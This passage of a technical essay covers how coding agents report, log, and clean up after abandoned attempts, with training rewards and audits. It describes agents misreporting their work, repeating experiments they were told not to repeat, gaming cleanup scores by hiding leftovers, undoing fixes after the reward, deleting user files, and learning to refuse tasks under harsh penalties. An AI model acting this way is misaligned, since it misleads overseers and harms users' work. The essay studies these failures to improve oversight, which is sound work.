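That judgement is open to doubt. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports with the records of the work and found that 162 of them (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. They also collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent admitted the error. In one, the agent passed 225 tests, pushed its work to a new branch in the wrong repository and reported "Done". The user questioned the report because the pull request still showed conflicts. Dealing with such a claim took an average of 4.3 further turns from the user and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time (median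 5.6 minutes). These figures leave out false claims that nobody noticed.

Reports may be especially misleading about abandoned plans. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) compared what coding agents planned, did and reported, using the same public collection of real sessions as Yang and colleagues. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its final report resembled the plan instead of the work. The measure is coarse, since it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and a typical report contains four claims. The finding doesn't establish that the reports were false, but it suggests that developers should explicitly ask agents to report abandoned attempts instead of expecting them to do so unprompted.

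The objection is that a long account of dead ends makes the important details hard to find. The median session that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich studied had 59 actions, so a report that covered them all would be about as long as the log. A developer skimming it could easily miss the line about a database that still costs money. The actual reports covered about one action in eleven, though the count includes actions such as reading a file, which leave nothing to disclose.

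An agent can satisfy both sides by reporting effects instead of actions. The checkout job may have taken hundreds of tool calls, but it involved two abandoned attempts and eight leftovers. The closing message should always include anything that remains, costs money, reached another person or destroyed data. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026), a set of tests for comparing models, applies part of this standard by counting runs in which an agent executes a destructive command and never mentions it.

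### A report on the checkout timeout

Suppose the agent has finished cleaning up, except that a colleague's view now reads the new database column and nobody has authorised a second message to the hosting provider. The agent could write:

> The checkout page no longer times out. The code opened a new connection to the payment service for every item in the basket, and I changed two lines so that it reuses one. I left three things for you to decide. The support ticket asking the hosting provider for more connections is still open. Shall I withdraw it? The column `cached_total` is still in the shared staging database because a colleague's view reads it. Could you check with them before anyone drops it? I kept `load_test.py` in case you want to use it again. Otherwise I'll delete it. Two earlier ideas failed. Caching prices saved 2 milliseconds out of 9 seconds, and precomputed totals made no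 difference, because neither reduced the number of connections. I removed everything else these attempts left behind, including a rented database that cost 6 dollars. The session record lists each change and how I reversed it.

A developer who stops reading the message halfway still learns the result and the open decisions. The message doesn't mention the config lines, the branch, the Redis library or the Redis server, because the agent removed them and nobody else was using them. If the config file causes trouble next week, the developer can look up what the agent did to it.

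### Records that survive a rollback

Such a short message is acceptable only if the full record exists and the agent can't alter it. Users' accounts suggest these records are useful. Of the 25 reports about trace logs in Hapuarachchi's survey of 50 systems, 7 describe a full recovery, none describes an outright failure, and the other 18 describe partial or unclear outcomes. Someone could use the logs to work out what had gone wrong and repair it, but the logs didn't restore anything on their own. These counts have the same reporting bias as the rest of the survey.

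Undo can destroy this record if it deletes the conversation along with the agent's changes. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness that avoids this by keeping the record separate from the model's input. The harness adds every message, tool call, result and rewind to a numbered log and never removes an entry. Before each model call, it rebuilds the conversation from that log.

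Suppose entry 6 in the log belongs to a failed attempt and the agent goes back to entry 5. L3M adds entry 7 to mark the rewind and leaves entry 6 out of the conversation from then on, but the user can still find it in the log. L3M also restores the files from copies it saved before each edit. Only the harness writes the log, and the log remains after L3M deletes the agent's working folder, permissions and mail. This protection doesn't hold if a person has given the agent an unrestricted shell.

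The log also covers actions that L3M can't reverse, such as a request to a website, so the user can use it to answer the third question in the disclosure test. L3M records each outside action before it starts. If the harness crashes before the reply arrives, the log contains the request but not its outcome, and someone has to check with the service. Git may also delete the saved file copies when it clears out old data. The user can then still read about an edit but can't undo it.

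### What the agent itself should remember

The user can consult a complete log, but an agent has to fit what it remembers into its context window. If a rewind removes every trace of the failed approach from the conversation, the agent may try it again, but if everything stays, old output takes up space and may mislead the agent.

In AgentRewind, the agent writes a short note before it rewinds, summarising what it learned, such as which hypotheses it ruled out and what it could try instead. The harness adds this note, along with those from earlier rewinds, to the restored conversation. On Zhuang and colleagues' engineering tasks, removing the notes, so that the agent forgot the discarded attempt, cut GPT-5.4's success rate from 87.8% to 51.2%, lower than when it couldn't rewind at all. Rewinding only the files, which keeps the whole old conversation as well as the notes, also did worse than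 the full system.

Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 stuck runs and told the agents to try a different approach. Agents that could rewind recovered in 30% of cases, compared with 8% for agents that had to continue from where they were. AgentRewind keeps the abandoned part of a run for the user too. Each rewind starts a new log file, labelled with the run and step it branched from. Rewinding doesn't change the git history in the main project folder, so any failed commits there remain.

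Fuller records helped more in *LEAF* (2026), a study of robots controlled by AI agents. Of 57 tasks that had first failed, agents solved 14 within three attempts when they started each retry with no memory, 22 when they kept only camera images, and 36 when they kept the full history. This doesn't contradict the finding that long coding sessions benefit from a shorter note, because a few attempts at sorting cubes may never fill a context window.

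A note is useful only if it correctly explains the failure. In *LongPuzzleBench* (2026), which tests agents on visual puzzles, none of 126 retries completed its level under any memory condition, and 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before. All 24 summaries of the earlier failures listed execution problems or missing observations as the cause, such as a click that hadn't registered. None identified the real cause, which was that the puzzle had no free holes left, and 15 included an instruction to resume the failed attempt.

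A correct note about a failed attempt may not stop an agent from repeating it. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions included a note that training a model for 100 epochs (passes through the data) had failed and should not be tested again. The agent repeated the experiment at least six times, arguing that the context had changed. A harness could enforce the most important lessons by blocking the failed command or requiring the agent to provide new evidence before it tries again.

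*Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) proposes having a separate agent write the note. After each attempt, this agent examines the files and briefly records what failed, and the research agent reads the note before choosing its next experiment. This should make the note less dependent on the research agent's excuses. The separate agent should write it before the cleanup, which may remove the evidence it needs.

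The harness also has to decide what to do with the rest of the conversation. *The Hidden Costs of Forgetting* (Vallecillos-Ruiz, Bouzenia and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of deleting older material. Two coding agents, Mini-SWE-agent and Trae agent, each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified once under each of 42 deletion rules and five times with nothing deleted, for a total of 4,700 runs per agent. All runs used the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The rules varied in what the harness deleted, how much it deleted, and whether the two most recent turns were exempt.

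When the harness exempted recent turns from deletion, the number of solved tasks fell significantly in only 5 of 42 comparisons with runs where nothing was deleted. Without the exemption, it fell significantly in 19. The table shows the results of deleting everything of a given type except in the last two turns. Cost is relative to runs with nothing deleted.

| What the harness deleted | Mini-SWE-agent, tasks solved | Mini-SWE-agent, cost | Trae agent, tasks solved | Trae agent, cost |
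|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.6 | 1.00 | 74.6 | 1.00 |
| The model's reasoning | 74 | 1.44 | 72 | 1.22 |
| Tool output | 69 | 1.20 | 70 | 1.67 |
| Reasoning, tool calls and output | 59 | 1.97 | 43 | 3.36 |

The agents usually didn't need their old reasoning. When they lost tool output, they often still solved the task by rereading the files. Under the most drastic rule in the table, the share of Trae agent's file reads that repeated earlier ones rose to 7.5 times its normal level.

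Deletion didn't save money either. Model providers charge less for the part of a request that matches the beginning of the previous one. When the harness deletes something from the middle of a conversation, everything after it is billed at full price again. With this discount included, deletion that spared recent turns didn't lower the estimated cost in any of 42 comparisons, and it raised the cost significantly in 26. Returning to an earlier point and adding a note at the end should avoid most of this cost, since the beginning stays the same.

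Vallecillos-Ruiz and colleagues deleted material at random, so their results don't establish that failed attempts are safe to remove. Output from an abandoned approach is probably less useful than average, but it can include files the agent still needs. In the checkout case, the agent may have first read the payment code while working on the cache. The harness should therefore let the agent look up removed output in the log. It should also remove whole turns and leave a notice in their place. When the harness deleted random words from recent output, Trae agent sometimes mistook what was left for damaged files and tried to repair them.

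If an agent has to rewind before it finishes cleaning up, its note should also list the leftovers that the rewind won't remove, such as the Redis server.

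## Training agents to clean up

Harnesses can restore files and hold back messages, but an agent still has to decide what to do about the leftovers that harnesses miss. Developers could train the agent to make those decisions well. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This does little to teach a model behaviour that doesn't affect the score.

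### Why ordinary training may not teach cleanup

Training methods for coding agents usually score the final result. When Liu and colleagues train a model with SPROUT, each attempt runs in its own virtual machine. The task's tests run at the end, and the reward is 1 if they pass and 0 if they don't. *Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar setup, in which the training program creates a container for each prompt and the agent can't write to anything outside it. If the agent leaves a Redis server running in the container, no user encounters it, and the score is the same as if the agent had stopped it.

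Cleanup can even lower an agent's score when steps are limited. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026), for example, allows 60 model calls per trial, so an agent that uses some of them for cleanup may run out before it solves the task.

Some leftovers do affect the result. Half-finished edits can break the tests, and a forgotten server can block the port that the next one needs. Training will therefore probably teach an agent to remove leftovers that interfere with its own work, but teach it little about the rest.

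This argument is an inference, and the evidence on it is indirect and mixed. In *RepoClean*, three models removed far less obsolete code when the request didn't mention cleanup, while their repair scores changed much less, as one would expect of models trained to pass tests. But Goel and colleagues found that scratch scripts and debug prints almost never survive into successful patches, even though most would not have made a test fail. Models may have learned this habit from human programmers' tidy commits or from training in which someone also graded the patch, but AI companies don't publish everything they reward in training.

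A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, score only one of them on cleanup, and then count what each leaves on a machine. Counting one model's leftovers before and after ordinary training would be easier, and would show whether the habit of cleaning up gets weaker.

### Robots that had to reset themselves

Earlier researchers working with robots had to deal with leftovers, because a robot's workshop can't be swapped for a fresh copy. If the robot knocks a puck off the table, someone has to put the puck back before it can practise again. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) reduced this work by training two policies, or rules for choosing actions, together. The forward policy attempts the task, and the reset policy then tries to return everything to a normal starting state.

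The reset policy can also veto an action. Before the forward policy takes action a in state s, the system checks whether

Q_reset(s, a) > Q_min

where Q_reset estimates how well the reset policy would do afterwards. If a reset scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, Q_reset is roughly the probability of getting back. When the estimate is too low, the system cancels the action and the reset policy takes over. As the reset policy improves, it approves more actions, so the robot can explore further.

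In a small grid world, raising Q_min from 0 to 0.4 cut manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. On a simulated puck-pushing task, the method needed half as many manual resets as ordinary training to reach the same reward. For a simulated robot running near a cliff, it needed about a tenth as many as ordinary training and reached a higher reward.

POLAR's rule of blocking calls that score below 0.80 for reversibility resembles this veto, but it relies on a written plan, whereas Eysenbach and colleagues use a learned estimate. The reset policy returns to the starting state, which suits a robot that is only practising. It is less suitable for an agent with a user, because it would remove the two-line checkout fix along with the leftovers.

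### Penalties for side effects

A second line of research tried to keep the result and discourage everything else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the task reward at each step:

reward = r(s, a) − β × d(current state; baseline state)

The baseline is the state the agent's surroundings should resemble, d measures how far the current state is from it, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

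Their measure, relative reachability, counts lost options. Let R(x; y) be 1 if the agent is already in state y, and smaller the more steps it needs to get from x to y. With s for the current state, s′ for the baseline and N possible states z, the penalty is

d(s; s′) = (1/N) × Σ max(R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0)

where the sum runs over all z. Breaking a hundred vases rules out more states than breaking one, so it costs more. A simpler measure that asks only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline gives both the maximum penalty.

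The baseline determines whether the agent gains anything by undoing its changes. One candidate is the starting state, which Krakovna and colleagues tested in a grid world where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer. The agent took the dish off the belt because the starting state would be out of reach once the customer had eaten the sushi. An agent trained this way would have a reason to stop other users from adding rows to a shared database.

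The inaction baseline is the state that would exist now if the agent had done nothing. Under this baseline, the agent has no reason to interfere with the customer's sushi. But in another test, the agent earned its reward by lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent put it back on the belt after collecting the reward. Researchers call this offsetting. In the checkout case, the agent would be offsetting if it passed the tests and then reverted the fix.

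The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action only with doing nothing at that moment. It stopped the agent from returning the vase, but it also removes the reason to clean up. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives a penalty when it opens the door. After that, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no incentive to close the door.

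| Baseline | Does undoing its own leftovers pay? | What else pays? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | yes | preventing or reversing other people's changes |
| Inaction | yes | undoing the result, once the agent has its reward |
| Stepwise inaction | no | nothing, but a rented database would keep running |

The first two rows match the two meanings of "undo" in the timeout and currency code example. The first is to restore the state before the attempt, and the second is to produce the state that would exist now if the attempt had not been made. Cleanup needs the second, the inaction baseline, plus some protection for the result.

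In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues suggested such a protection, rewarding the agent in every state where the task remains complete. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) objects that a large enough reward could outweigh real damage, that some tasks have no clear finished state, and that an agent rewarded for as long as its work stands has a reason to resist being switched off. The paper calls offsetting "still an unsolved problem". These objections are weaker for a coding agent, because tests can define the finished state and the training program can run them once, after the agent has stopped. An agent that reverts its fix before the tests run loses the reward.

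### Measuring options instead of states

A larger weakness of reachability for cleanup is that it penalises lost options, but most residue can still be removed. The version of the measure that ignores the number of steps does not penalise a stray script that the agent could delete at any time, or a rented database that it could cancel. A forgotten server mostly wastes memory and money rather than removing options.

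Attainable utility preservation, a related method, compares how well the agent could pursue a set of other goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, define the reward as

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

Here Qᵢ is the best the agent could achieve on goal i after taking action a, or after doing nothing (∅), and λ is the weight of the penalty. The other goals can be random, and in one grid world, five were enough to keep the agent from irreversibly pushing a crate into a corner. The formula uses the stepwise baseline and counts gains as well as losses, so it could penalize the agent once for renting a database and again for deleting it.

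The approach closest to the purpose of cleanup is the one Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2020. They assume that someone will want another task done in the same place, and that nobody resets it in between. The agent receives an extra reward

β × D(s) × Σ F(i) × Vᵢ(s)

where F(i) is the probability of future task i, and D(s) is 1 at the end of the current task and smaller before that. Vᵢ is γ to the power of the number of steps task i would take, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a later task that takes 20 steps on a clean machine is worth 0.82. If leftovers stretch it to 25 steps, it is worth 0.78, and the difference is the price of the mess. To avoid the sushi problem, the full version gives no extra credit for future tasks that would have been impossible anyway.

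A trainer could apply this to coding agents by giving a second agent a new task on the same machine and adding the second agent's score to the first agent's reward. Studies of inherited work suggest that agents would learn to remove failed code, because it hurts later attempts, but would learn little about removing stray scripts, because untidiness hardly affects success. The method also requires extra compute for the second run.

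All these experiments took place in tiny worlds. Krakovna and colleagues note that exact relative reachability, which compares all pairs of states, is impractical in anything larger than a grid world. A language model could write a simplified model of a real situation for computing such penalties, but the simplified model might be unreliable. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tested five language models by having each formalise nine simple games three times. Of the 135 formalisations, 134 passed a strict check that they ran and were consistent, but only 28 matched the reference version exactly.

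### Learning what can be undone

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, in *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), found a way to estimate reversibility without a model of the world. Their program learns to predict which of two events from a past run came first. If two events always occur in the same order, the agent probably can't get back from the later one to the earlier. For example, a vase is always intact before it is broken, but a door can be open before or after it is closed. The agent can then avoid actions that the program rates as irreversible.

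*Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises the method for judging reversibility only within a fixed time window and for using one threshold for all situations. It replaces the predictor with a running estimate of whether the agent returns to an earlier state within K steps, and adds an explicit rollback.

Both methods learn from what agents have done, which is a problem if the agents never cleaned up. In the logs of such agents, a folder without `load_test.py` always comes before a folder with it. A program that learns from the order of events would classify writing a scratch file as irreversible, even though the file could have been deleted. The logs would have to include some runs in which people, or agents instructed to do so, cleaned up.

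### What language-model agents have learned so far

Research on language-model agents has concentrated on recovering from failed attempts. Ye and colleagues give an agent a rewind function that returns its environment to an earlier state, and train it to decide when to use it and what to write down first. They reward the note by the difference

progress after the rewind − progress in the abandoned branch

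measured from the state the agent returned to.

An untrained agent's success fell slightly in all four test environments when it was given the rewind function, for example from 6.0% to 5.5% in the puzzle game Sokoban. The trained agent's success in Minesweeper rose from 58.8% without rewinding to 63.5% with it, and to 95.3% with up to three attempts guided by its notes. The best competing method reached 70.8% under the same conditions. The rewind function removes everything the abandoned branch changed, so the agent never practises cleaning up. It does learn when to give up, which an agent that cleans up after itself also needs to recognise.

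*STATE2STATE* (Lei, Zhu and colleagues, August 2026) comes closer to a cleanup exercise by training an agent to bring about a given state. A program first explores an environment with random actions and records the text descriptions it receives. It keeps only descriptions that it can reproduce three times by repeating the same actions. During training, the agent starts from the original state, sees the target description and has to reach a state that matches it. The reward is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, so nobody has to write tasks or tests.

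Lei and colleagues used this to prepare agents for ordinary reinforcement learning in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld, a simulation of school experiments. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Model and environment | Before training | State2State only | Ordinary training only | State2State, then ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 33.5 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 92.0 |
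| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 23.6 | 21.0 | 49.6 | 55.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 75.2 | 77.2 | 92.4 | 97.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 31.5 | 33.1 | 52.1 | 56.0 |

Models given this preparation did better in every case after ordinary training, though they also had more training in total. Random exploration produced better targets than exploration by a language model, which tended to visit states that resemble human tasks.

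None of this taught cleanup, since the agent always moves from the start to an explored state. A trainer could swap the two, so that the agent begins in the explored state and has to restore the original. For real work, the target would have to be the original state plus the deliverable, or the agent would learn to delete its own fix. The match would also have to cover more than the text the agent sees, because a description of a folder doesn't mention a running server, and an agent could match it while leaving the server on. Lei and colleagues haven't tested the method on software engineering.

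SPROUT, from October 2026, uses its checkpoints to make failed attempts more useful for training. For each task, Liu and colleagues collect eight attempts: two that start from the beginning, and three that branch from a saved point in each of those two. If both of the first attempts fail, the model reads the test results, picks promising points to return to and writes the first step of each new branch. Liu and colleagues then hide the test results during training, so the model learns to take the better step without them.

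They trained the open model Qwen3.8-27B this way and compared it with GRPO, a standard method that starts every attempt from the beginning. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved.

| | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7 | 37.2 | 49.4 |
| Standard GRPO | 74.5 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| SPROUT | 84.3 | 40.7 | 64.0 |

A training step also took 2.28 hours with SPROUT, compared with 3.77 without it. The middle row shows that standard training improved the model on one set of coding tasks but made it worse on the other two, so skills that the reward doesn't cover can evidently decline.

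SPROUT wasn't built to teach cleanup either, and it may provide less practice at it than ordinary training. When a branch succeeds after both first attempts have failed, the model learns from the part before the branch and the new continuation, while the failed ending is discarded along with whatever it left behind. The ban on background processes also means the model never has to stop a server.

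The same machinery could instead be used to train agents to clean up. In the checkout case, a trainer could save the machine's state when the agent gives up on the cache and start all eight attempts from there. Each attempt would start with the same script, config lines, branch, library and server, so differences in what was left at the end would come from how well each agent cleaned up. The checkpoint would have to include running processes, as DeltaBox's checkpoints do.

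### A reward for cleanup

A simple reward of this kind could be

r = S − w × u − v × d

where S is 1 if the tests pass and 0 if not, u is the number of leftovers the agent should have removed, and d is the number of things it wrongly deleted. Because a wrong deletion usually does more harm than a leftover, v is larger than w.

Suppose a trainer builds a simulated version of the checkout task in which nobody has read the support ticket or used the new column, and the agent has permission to undo all eight leftovers. Eight runs all fix the page. GRPO compares each run with its group:

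advantage = (r − m) / σ

where m is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. Training makes the behaviour in runs with a positive advantage more likely and the behaviour in the others less likely. If all rewards are equal, σ is 0 and every advantage is set to 0. With w = 0.05 and v = 0.5, the eight runs come out as follows.

| Runs | Leftovers | Wrong deletions | Advantage, success only | Reward with cleanup terms | Advantage with cleanup terms |
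|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.95 |
| C, D and E | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | +0.32 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.95 |
| G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | +1.58 |
| H | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | −1.58 |

If success is the only criterion, all eight runs score 1 and the model learns nothing from the group. Lei and colleagues discard such groups during training and collect new ones. With the cleanup terms added, G scores higher than A and B because it removed everything it should have, while they removed nothing. H scores lowest because it deleted something that belonged to the developer, even though it left no mess.

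This reward uses the inaction baseline but exempts the fix. In a simulation, the trainer can produce that baseline by running a second copy of the machine with the same scripted colleagues and no agent. The agent is then responsible for any differences between the copies, except for noise such as timestamps and caches, and anything the colleagues did differently in response to the agent.

If all eight runs succeed and none deletes anything wrongly, r − m and σ are both proportional to w, so dividing by σ cancels w out. Even a tiny weight then separates tidy runs from messy ones. But if seven runs leave nothing behind and one leaves a single stray file, that run's advantage is −2.65, larger in magnitude than any in the table. The trainer should therefore leave trivial files out of the count.

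### When the weights are wrong

An agent often can't be sure that a file is its own. Let q be the probability that deleting it is a mistake. Leaving it costs w if it is a leftover, and deleting it costs v if it isn't, so deletion pays when

(1 − q) × w > q × v, which means q < w / (w + v)

With the weights above, the limit is 1 in 11, so the agent gains by deleting any file that it is at least 91% sure is safe to delete. If the trainer sets v equal to w, the agent gains by deleting whenever a mistake is less likely than not, and people can lose files they wanted to keep, such as photo collections.

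In the earlier example of the stray script, deletion was worthwhile only if the agent was wrong less than once in 240 times. To match that threshold, v must be 239 times w, or 11.95 if w stays at 0.05. If the agent then has an 80% chance of succeeding at a task and a 10% chance of deleting something by accident, its expected reward is 0.8 − 1.195, or about −0.4. Refusing the task earns 0, so the agent learns to do nothing.

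The trainer can avoid this by shrinking both weights, for example to w = 0.002 and v = 0.478, which keeps their ratio the same but makes the expected reward for the task about 0.75. Since w cancels out among successful, careful runs, the agent still learns tidiness from those runs even when w is small. A single v is also crude, because it can penalize deleting a scratch note as much as deleting a family photo. The penalty should grow with the value of what the agent destroyed.

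Setting w too high also leads to inaction. At 0.2 per leftover, a successful run scores −0.6 if it leaves all eight behind, so an agent that hasn't yet learned to clean up does better by giving up at once, or by avoiding experiments that might leave something behind. Turner and colleagues found the same effect in attainable utility preservation. Reaching the goal ends the episode, which makes the other goals unattainable, so the reward for finishing is 1 − λ. With λ above 1, their agent never finished. Lindner and colleagues expect a similar problem wherever small actions have many unpredictable consequences, because a penalty strong enough to prevent real damage also discourages ordinary work.

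*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes adjusting λ during operation, rather than guessing its value, to keep the long-run rate of bad outcomes under control. This method depends on detecting those outcomes, but many wrong deletions go unnoticed at first.

No choice of weights prevents an agent from hiding what it left behind instead of removing it. If the scoring program checks only the project folder, run A can raise its reward as much by moving `load_test.py` to another folder as by deleting it. If the program relies on `git status`, the agent can commit its scratch files or add them to the list of files that git ignores. If it relies on the agent's own provenance record, the agent can avoid the penalty for an item by never listing it. A larger w increases the reward for all of these. The remedy is to inspect the whole machine and every simulated service, using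 records the agent can't change.

### Training, prompts and disposable sandboxes

A disposable sandbox works no matter how badly the agent behaves. If the session crashes, even a well-trained agent can't clean up, but the sandbox still disappears with everything in it. However, deleting the sandbox doesn't remove things outside it, such as a rented database or a support ticket, and it discards useful load tests along with useless ones.

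A developer can use a prompt to tell the agent what they want today, such as to keep load tests or never touch the staging database. The agent could not have learned these preferences in earlier training. Prompts are also very easy to change. But the agent has to remember and obey them for hours, and the accident reports that Zhong and colleagues collected include many cases in which agents forgot their instructions and many in which they disobeyed them.

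Training is best suited to judgements that nobody can write down in advance, such as whether a config line still counts as the agent's after the developer has edited it. It could also build habits that don't depend on an instruction staying in the context, such as choosing a unique name for a database before renting it. These habits would apply outside the sandbox too, provided that the training environment includes a simulated hosting provider that bills for what the agent rents. Zhou and colleagues reasonably exclude writable outside services from *Belayer*'s guarantee, because a model in training may do anything. An agent trained only in sealed containers will therefore have no practice with real paid services before it is deployed.

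## Auditing what an agent left behind

A cleanup audit compares the state of the whole machine, and of every service the agent could reach, before and after a task. It then identifies who caused each difference. Trainers can turn the result into a reward, and developers can use it to compare models before giving one access to a shared database.

### The audit, step by step

Suppose a test team wants to audit an agent on the checkout case. The team builds a copy of the shop with a simulated hosting provider, and decides in advance that the deliverable is the two-line fix and any tests of it. The audit then has five steps:

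1. Record the state of files, git, processes, packages, databases and rented resources.
2. Run the task while logging file changes, new processes and outgoing requests.
3. Record the state again when the agent sends its final message, and once more a few minutes after the session closes.
4. Subtract the deliverable and the expected by-products, such as caches.
5. Assign each remaining change to the agent, the harness, the user or some other cause.

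The team needs the log because a before-and-after comparison gives the same result whether the agent wrote and deleted `load_test.py` or never wrote it. Without the log, the team can count what is left but not what the agent cleaned up. Comparing the two readings at the end shows which helper processes the harness stops when it closes and which it leaves running.

The team can find the expected by-products by using a script to apply the finished fix to a clean copy, running the project's tests, and listing the caches and build files that appear.

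Each part of the system needs its own record, and each record has gaps. (A checksum is a short value calculated from a file's contents, so it almost always changes when they do.)

| Part of the system | What to record | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|
| Files | path, size and checksum of every file, including temporary and home folders | files on other machines; who made a change |
| Git state | branches, stashes, worktrees, settings and ignored files | commits that no branch points to; anything outside the repository |
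| Processes and ports | each process with its start time and parent; each open port | jobs scheduled for later |
| Packages | names and versions in every environment | software that the agent compiled or copied by hand |
| Databases | table structure and a checksum of each table's rows | values that changed and changed back; who changed them |
| Outgoing requests | time, address, contents and reply | requests that bypass the logging program; what the receiver did next |

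The request log can show that the agent asked the hosting provider to delete the rented database, but the deletion may have failed later, so the team should also get the provider's list of active resources. However, checking only the final state can miss a duplicate charge, so Sah and colleagues record outside effects in UndoBench.

### Who caused each change

Two control runs explain many of the differences. In one, the model ends its turn immediately, so any new files and processes come from the harness. The other is the run with scripted colleagues and no agent, which also supplies the baseline for a cleanup reward. To explain the remaining differences, the team needs evidence from the log, such as the command that created a file. The log has to record each process's parent when the process starts, because an orphaned process no longer shows which program launched it.

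Some files in a saved folder don't come from the run being audited. *VeriEvolve* (2026), which develops tests for tool-using agents, had to remove duplicate files before rescoring saved folders. File synchronisation had created the duplicates after the runs, adding a 2 to each original name. The paper also excluded 60 snapshots left over from an earlier run with the same name, so testers, like agents, need to clean up after their runs.

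Labels make it easier to tell what an agent created. *TestJack* (2026), a system in which an agent audits coding benchmarks, tells the agent to label its containers and images with the task and trial. At the end, the agent removes the containers with that label, lists what remains and notes any leftovers in its report. Removing only labeled containers protects the user's other containers, but the agent will miss any of its own that it forgot to label.

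### Two measures of cleanup

Let K be the set of leftovers that the agent created and should have removed, and X the set of things it removed while cleaning up. Removal includes stopping a process or reverting an edit. The two measures are

share of residue removed = |K ∩ X| / |K|

share of removals that were right = |K ∩ X| / |X|

where K ∩ X contains the leftovers that the agent correctly removed. The table compares three imaginary agents that each created eight leftovers. The last column combines the two shares into an F1 score, a standard kind of average that is high only if both shares are high.

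| Agent | Leftovers removed | Other things removed | Share of residue removed | Share of removals that were right | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 7 | 0 | 87.5% | 100% | 93% |
| Careless | 2 | 0 | 25% | 100% | 40% |
| Destructive | 8 | 24 | 100% | 25% | 40% |

The careless and destructive agents get the same combined score and the same ordinary average (62.5%). But the careless agent left six things for the developer to tidy, while the destructive agent deleted 24 things it should have kept.

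The team should count what disappeared rather than the commands that removed it. If the 24 things were files in one folder and the agent deleted them with a single `rm -rf`, counting commands would show that 8 of 9 removals were right, or 89%. The team should also report how many leftovers remain, since an agent that creates 100 and removes 90 leaves more behind than one that creates two and removes one. If an agent removes nothing, the second share is 0/0, and the team should record it as missing rather than perfect.

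Neither share reflects the value of what the agent removed, so wrong removals also need a list that a person can read.

### OpenAI's reversion tests

No public benchmark appears to score leftover files, processes and outside calls together. The closest published measure is a test in which OpenAI's models have to revert their own changes after a long run while protecting simulated user work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) report scores for this test and for a separate test of avoiding destructive actions. The best possible score on each is 1.

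| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

GPT-5.3-Codex has the second-best score for avoiding destructive actions but the worst scores for reverting its own changes and preserving the user's, so a developer who saw only the first column would badly misjudge how it cleans up. A developer would also need both of the last two columns, because GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved user work almost as often as GPT-5.5 but was far less likely to revert its own changes perfectly.

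OpenAI trained its agents to undo their own work. The cards don't give the number of tests or define a perfect reversion, and OpenAI chose long, difficult runs, so the scores don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. OpenAI has also released several stronger models since GPT-5.5.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a test that placed user changes where the model might overwrite them. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites but only 0.44 for both avoiding them and completing the task. If both scores cover the same runs, Sol left the user's changes alone but failed the task in 39% of them. An agent can therefore score well on avoidance while completing few tasks.

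### Tasks that provoke abandonment

An agent that finds the right approach at once has little to clean up, so the tasks in an audit should have an obvious first approach that fails. The checkout case works this way because slow price lookups are a plausible cause of the timeouts. One task in RigorBench, a benchmark of engineering habits, involves parsing dates with an old time-zone library that fails when the clocks change. One agent replaced the library in the code with a newer Python module. An auditor could check whether the old library was still installed or listed in the project's requirements.

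To test for over-deletion, the team can add files that belong to the user but look like scratch work, such as a `tmp_results.csv` from last week. A careful agent should be able to tell who owns each file from its date or git history, but not from its name. Some files should also change during the run, because a list made at the start won't show those edits.

Adding a process that must keep running shows whether the agent identifies its own processes or stops everything with the same name. In the checkout case, the team could start a second Redis server on port 6380 for another project. `pkill redis-server` would stop both servers, while stopping the process on port 6379 would stop only the agent's server.

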